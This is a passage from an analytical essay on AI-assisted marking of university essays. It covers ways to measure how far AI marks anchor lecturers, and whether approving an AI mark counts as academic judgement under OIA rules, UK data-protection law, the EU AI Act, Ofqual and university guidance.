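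Planted marks give only a rough estimate of the AI's pull on one lecturer. If her typical error is 5 marks and she receives six scripts with AI marks that are 10 too low, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way. An estimate of 0.4 could then mean anything from no pull to 0.8. With 20 lecturers marking six scripts each, the margin for the group falls to about 0.09, if their errors are independent. Departments should therefore use planted marks to test the workflow, not to assess individual lecturers.

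### Hiding the AI mark on 30 essays

A blind sample measures the pull on real work without any false marks. The software chooses 30 of the 300 essays at random and hides their AI marks and comments until the lecturer has saved a mark. She sees the AI mark first on the other 270. If she moves the same share of the way towards every AI mark, then

pull = 1 − (average gap when the AI mark is visible / average gap when it is hidden)

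Suppose the average gap between the AI's mark and the lecturer's is 5.2 on the 30 essays where the AI's mark is hidden at first, and 3.1 on the other 270. The AI's pull on her marks is then 1 − 3.1/5.2, or about 0.4. Careful lecturers lose almost no time, because they have to mark those 30 essays anyway. After saving her mark, the lecturer can look at the AI's and revise, so those students still get any benefit from it, but the calculation must use the mark she saved first.

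The estimate is imprecise. Even if the gaps follow a normal curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.55. The department would know that the AI marks had probably influenced the lecturer, but not how strongly. If the true pull were only 0.1, a sample of this size would usually fail to detect it.

The sample is even worse at showing whether the AI has made marks harsher overall. If the AI's marks are 4 too low on average and the pull is 0.4, final marks fall by 1.6 marks. The margin of error would be about 2.4 marks either way, so the department could easily find no significant change.

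The formula also doesn't separate anchoring from automation bias. The average gap would fall by 40% if the lecturer moved 40% of the way towards the AI mark on every essay, or if she approved 40% of the AI marks without checking them and ignored the rest. The share of exact matches helps to distinguish these cases. If she matches the AI exactly on 3% of essays when its mark is hidden and 43% when it is visible, she is probably approving many of the marks as they stand.

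The order of the essays also affects the estimate. If the hidden essays come late in the batch, she may already have picked up the software's standard from the visible ones, which would make the estimate too low. If she marks all 30 first, she avoids that problem, but any change in her standards as she gets tired or settles in will look like an effect of the AI.

Larger samples help more than refinements of this kind. Pooling four batches, with the AI mark hidden on 120 essays and visible on 1,080, narrows the interval to about 0.31 to 0.48, if neither the software nor the markers have changed much between batches. A department that wants an answer sooner could hide the AI mark on half of a single batch, which would give 150 essays in each group and an interval of about 0.29 to 0.49.

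## Does approving an AI mark count as the lecturer's own judgement?

A lecturer who approves an AI mark is responsible for it because of her role, however little of the essay she has read. The chair of an exam board likewise shares responsibility for hundreds of marks on scripts she has never opened. But to form her own judgement, the lecturer has to read the essay, compare it with the criteria and decide what mark it deserves. Rules on AI marking usually make clear who is responsible, but they differ in how much judgement they require from that person.

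### What the academic judgement rule protects

A student in England or Wales who is unhappy with how her university handled a complaint can take it to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). The OIA will not decide whether her essay deserved 58 or 64, because the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes a complaint "to the extent that it relates to matters of academic judgment" (quoted in *Mustafa, R (on the application of) v The Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education*).

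The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines academic judgement as a judgement about "a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", so a judgement does not qualify just because an academic made it. The definition normally covers marks and degree classes, but it does not cover the facts of a case, the fairness of a procedure, whether the university applied it correctly or whether there is evidence of bias.

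The words "to the extent" allow the OIA to consider one part of a complaint and not another. A student can't argue that her essay deserved a 2:1, but she can argue that the department had promised a lecturer would read every essay and that nobody read hers. If she wins, she is more likely to get a re-mark than a higher mark.

### Could AI marking weaken the protection?

Jim Dickinson's October 2026 Wonkhe article, *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card*, argues that AI marking could weaken universities' protection against challenges to marks. The courts have described any view of their own on a student's mark as "jejune and inappropriate", and the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) must not second-guess marks either. Dickinson explains that they defer because an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. A student cannot dispute that view but can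 dispute whether anyone formed one, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact that the OIA can investigate.

He also argues that a university saves time only if the academic does not really redo the thinking, and that the mark is then no longer her judgement. The first claim is a little too strong, because AI drafts might also save time on feedback.

The OIA's guidance supports Dickinson's central step because it treats facts and procedures as open to review. It does not establish that a mark loses its protection when software helped to produce it, because the OIA's test depends on the kind of question, not who answered it. What mark an essay deserves remains a question for an expert even if software answered it, so the OIA would still have no reason to substitute its own mark. The university's real risk is that it could no longer cite academic judgement to end a complaint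 that nobody had exercised it.

The definition in the University of Cambridge's *Academic Judgment* fits Dickinson's argument better, because it refers to the knowledge and expertise that staff and external examiners "draw upon in reaching an academic decision". A lecturer who approves an AI mark of 58 without reading the essay has used very little of her knowledge or expertise.

A complaint summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) suggests how a dispute might go. An MBA student said that the feedback on their dissertation was too generic, and that a detection tool had found the feedback to be partly AI-generated. The university denied using AI. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the staff member's account of how they had marked the work than to the detection tool, and it rejected the complaint. It also noted that two people had marked the dissertation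 and that an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

The OIA treated the quality of the feedback as a matter of academic judgement, but it still considered the evidence about whether AI had written it. In an AI-first workflow, the marker would have to explain what she did after seeing the AI mark, and the software's log might show that she had the essay open for only 40 seconds. A provisional mark saved before she saw the AI's would be much better evidence of her own judgement. However, the case is a weak guide to how the OIA would treat a mark from an openly AI-first workflow, because it concerned feedback and the university denied using AI.

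Dickinson's argument applies less easily to anchoring than to approval without reading. A lecturer who reads closely and gives 60 instead of 64 has formed a judgement, although not an independent one. Universities already accept such judgements in open second marking. If anchoring alone meant that a mark was not academic judgement, much ordinary second marking would lose its protection too. Dickinson cites the experiment with Greek schoolteachers as evidence that deference hurts students, but a teacher who corrects only part of an error may still have made a judgement, even if a poor one.

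The OIA's definition may soon change. According to Dickinson's *Students lose procedural rights in the OIA’s drive for simplicity*, the draft new scheme defines academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the appropriate expertise can make. He thinks this definition is clearer, but that the list of issues the OIA can review is less clear. In his October article he emphasises the word "someone", since software is not a person. That may read too much into one word, because the wording still describes a type of decision, and its more obvious use is against universities that call every staff decision academic judgement. According to the OIA's *Scheme Consultation* (2026), the consultation has closed and the Board has yet to consider final proposals. The OIA intends any revised scheme to take effect in autumn 2027.

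### Meaningful human involvement in UK data-protection law

Data-protection law restricts some decisions made without a person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent.

New rules replaced the UK's version of that article on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they moved from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, but the Act gives little detail.

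The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, gives more detail in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The table applies the guidance's criteria to two of the lecturers from the earlier example, both of whom submit the AI's mark of 58.

| What the ICO expects of the person | Reads closely but is anchored | Skims and approves |
|---|---|---|
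| Reviews the decision in time to have an actual impact on it | Yes | Only in form |
| Has the discretion and authority to change it | Yes | Yes |
| Understands the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Depends on her training | Depends on her training |
| Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Yes | No |

An AI-first workflow can therefore meet the draft criteria if the lecturer reads the work and is free to change the mark. The criteria test for automation bias and would mostly not detect anchoring. The ICO's only condition on timing is that the person must step in before the decision takes effect, so a lecturer who sees the AI mark first and approves it a week before results come out is in time.

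The training requirement may be hard to meet in full. Williamson describes large language models as "black boxes" whose outputs even expert designers cannot easily explain, so no lecturer could fully understand the logic behind a given mark. A department could still teach lecturers about known limitations, such as compression or a tendency to reward length.

The ICO's criteria for meaningful human involvement apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Suppose software marked 400 essays and lecturers moderated a sample of 40. By this standard, the other 360 marks would have had no meaningful human involvement, even if the lecturers found nothing wrong with the sample.

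These rules apply only to significant decisions. The ICO lists "awarding grades" among the decisions that may be significant because of their effect on access to education. The mark for one essay may make no difference to most students but lower another student's degree class. If an organisation can't confidently tell which people a decision will affect significantly, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone.

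If a mark were solely automated, the safeguards would entitle the student to information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the mark. A university that admitted to fully automated marking would also find it hard to refuse a challenge by citing academic judgement. Universities can avoid these duties by treating a lecturer's quick click as meaningful involvement, which gives them an incentive to do so.

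Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports a similar pattern in recruitment, where many employers described their software as decision support but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO (2026) also refers to evidence, in the impact assessment for its guidance, that organisations apply the requirement inconsistently. The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and the responses will inform the final version.

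### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, at every level of education, as high-risk. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. Those people must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

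Software that shows lecturers an AI mark before they make their own could meet these requirements by giving them suitable information and letting them change every mark. But knowing about a bias does not necessarily remove it, and attempts to reduce anchoring have had mixed results.

Whether the human judges first can affect whether a system counts as high-risk, although Article 14 does not require that order. Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including those intended to improve the result of a completed human activity. It can also exempt systems that detect departures from earlier decisions, provided they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern.

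Parallel blind marking is much closer to that example than AI-first marking is. A supplier still could not assume that the exemption applies, because it excludes systems that profile people, and software that gives every student a mark may do so.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act does not generally govern marking at UK universities, but it will affect suppliers that sell the same software in the EU.

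### Ofqual's rules for school and vocational qualifications

Ofqual's rules do not cover university degrees, but they are useful here because Ofqual has considered in more detail what a human marker contributes. Ofqual (2024) set out its policy on AI in April 2024 and last updated it on 16 July 2026. Williamson explained in January 2026 that using AI as the sole means of deciding a student's mark does not comply with Ofqual's rules. In a blog post on Williamson's paper, Ofqual (2026) described AI as promising for quality assurance and marker training but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking".

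The ban follows from how Ofqual defines an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" and who uses criteria to make judgements about what a learner has achieved. The words "or the review of marking" seem to allow an assessor to start from an AI mark, but she still has to judge the work.

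Williamson goes further and argues that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, which she takes to involve deliberation and to be "a cognitive activity about the cognition of others". If she is right, even an accurate AI mark of 58 contains no academic judgement for the lecturer to endorse, and any judgement has to come from the lecturer.

Her argument allows for a different answer on simple questions. If the answer to a question is "oxygen", examiners can decide in advance which misspellings to accept and write that decision into a scoring rule. Software that applies the rule is carrying out the examiners' judgement. A lecturer who wrote such a rule could reasonably call the resulting marks her own without looking at each script. She could not say the same of an essay mark from a language model, because a rubric leaves most of the judging to the model.

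Some awarding bodies, which issue these qualifications, have turned the principle into instructions. Under NCFE's *Using AI with confidence*, assessors must review every submission in full and check the AI's output for accuracy, bias and fit with the criteria, even though this may reduce the time saved. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* requires centres to provide guidance on resolving discrepancies between the assessor's judgement and the AI's output. That requirement makes most sense if the assessor has her own judgement to compare, because if she sees the AI mark first and is drawn towards it, there may be no discrepancy to resolve.

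### What universities require of their lecturers

The University of Exeter also tells staff, in its *Guidance on use of artificial intelligence in marking and feedback*, that AI should support academic judgement and not replace it, and that they should be open with students about when and how they use it. This openness would help a student who wanted to question how her essay was marked, especially if the university told her whether the lecturer had seen an AI mark before reading it.

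A set of marking principles published by Times Higher Education makes the human assessor responsible for the quality, accuracy and fairness of every mark, and rules out challenges to academic judgement. Ruling out these challenges presupposes that the assessor has exercised judgement, but an assessor can be responsible for a mark without having done so. A lecturer who skimmed the essay would be fully responsible for the mark, but the student would still have good reason to ask whether anyone had judged her work.

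LSE's (2025) guidance on AI-assisted marking sets firmer limits. AI tools may not make marking decisions independently, replace the first marker's academic judgement, or replace second markers or moderators. The guidance describes uses such as linking a marker's own feedback notes to the rubric and turning handwritten notes into digital text. Both start with notes a person has already made, so in practice the lecturer reads the work first.

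None of these provisions settles whether the lecturer or the software should judge first. An AI-first workflow could comply with Exeter's principle or LSE's ban on independent decisions, provided that the lecturer reads each essay and makes up her own mind. It is harder to reconcile with LSE's rule that AI tools cannot "effect any calibration", meaning that they must not bring markers to a common standard. If lecturers see an AI mark beside every essay and gradually adopt the software's standard, the software has calibrated them, even if nobody intended it.
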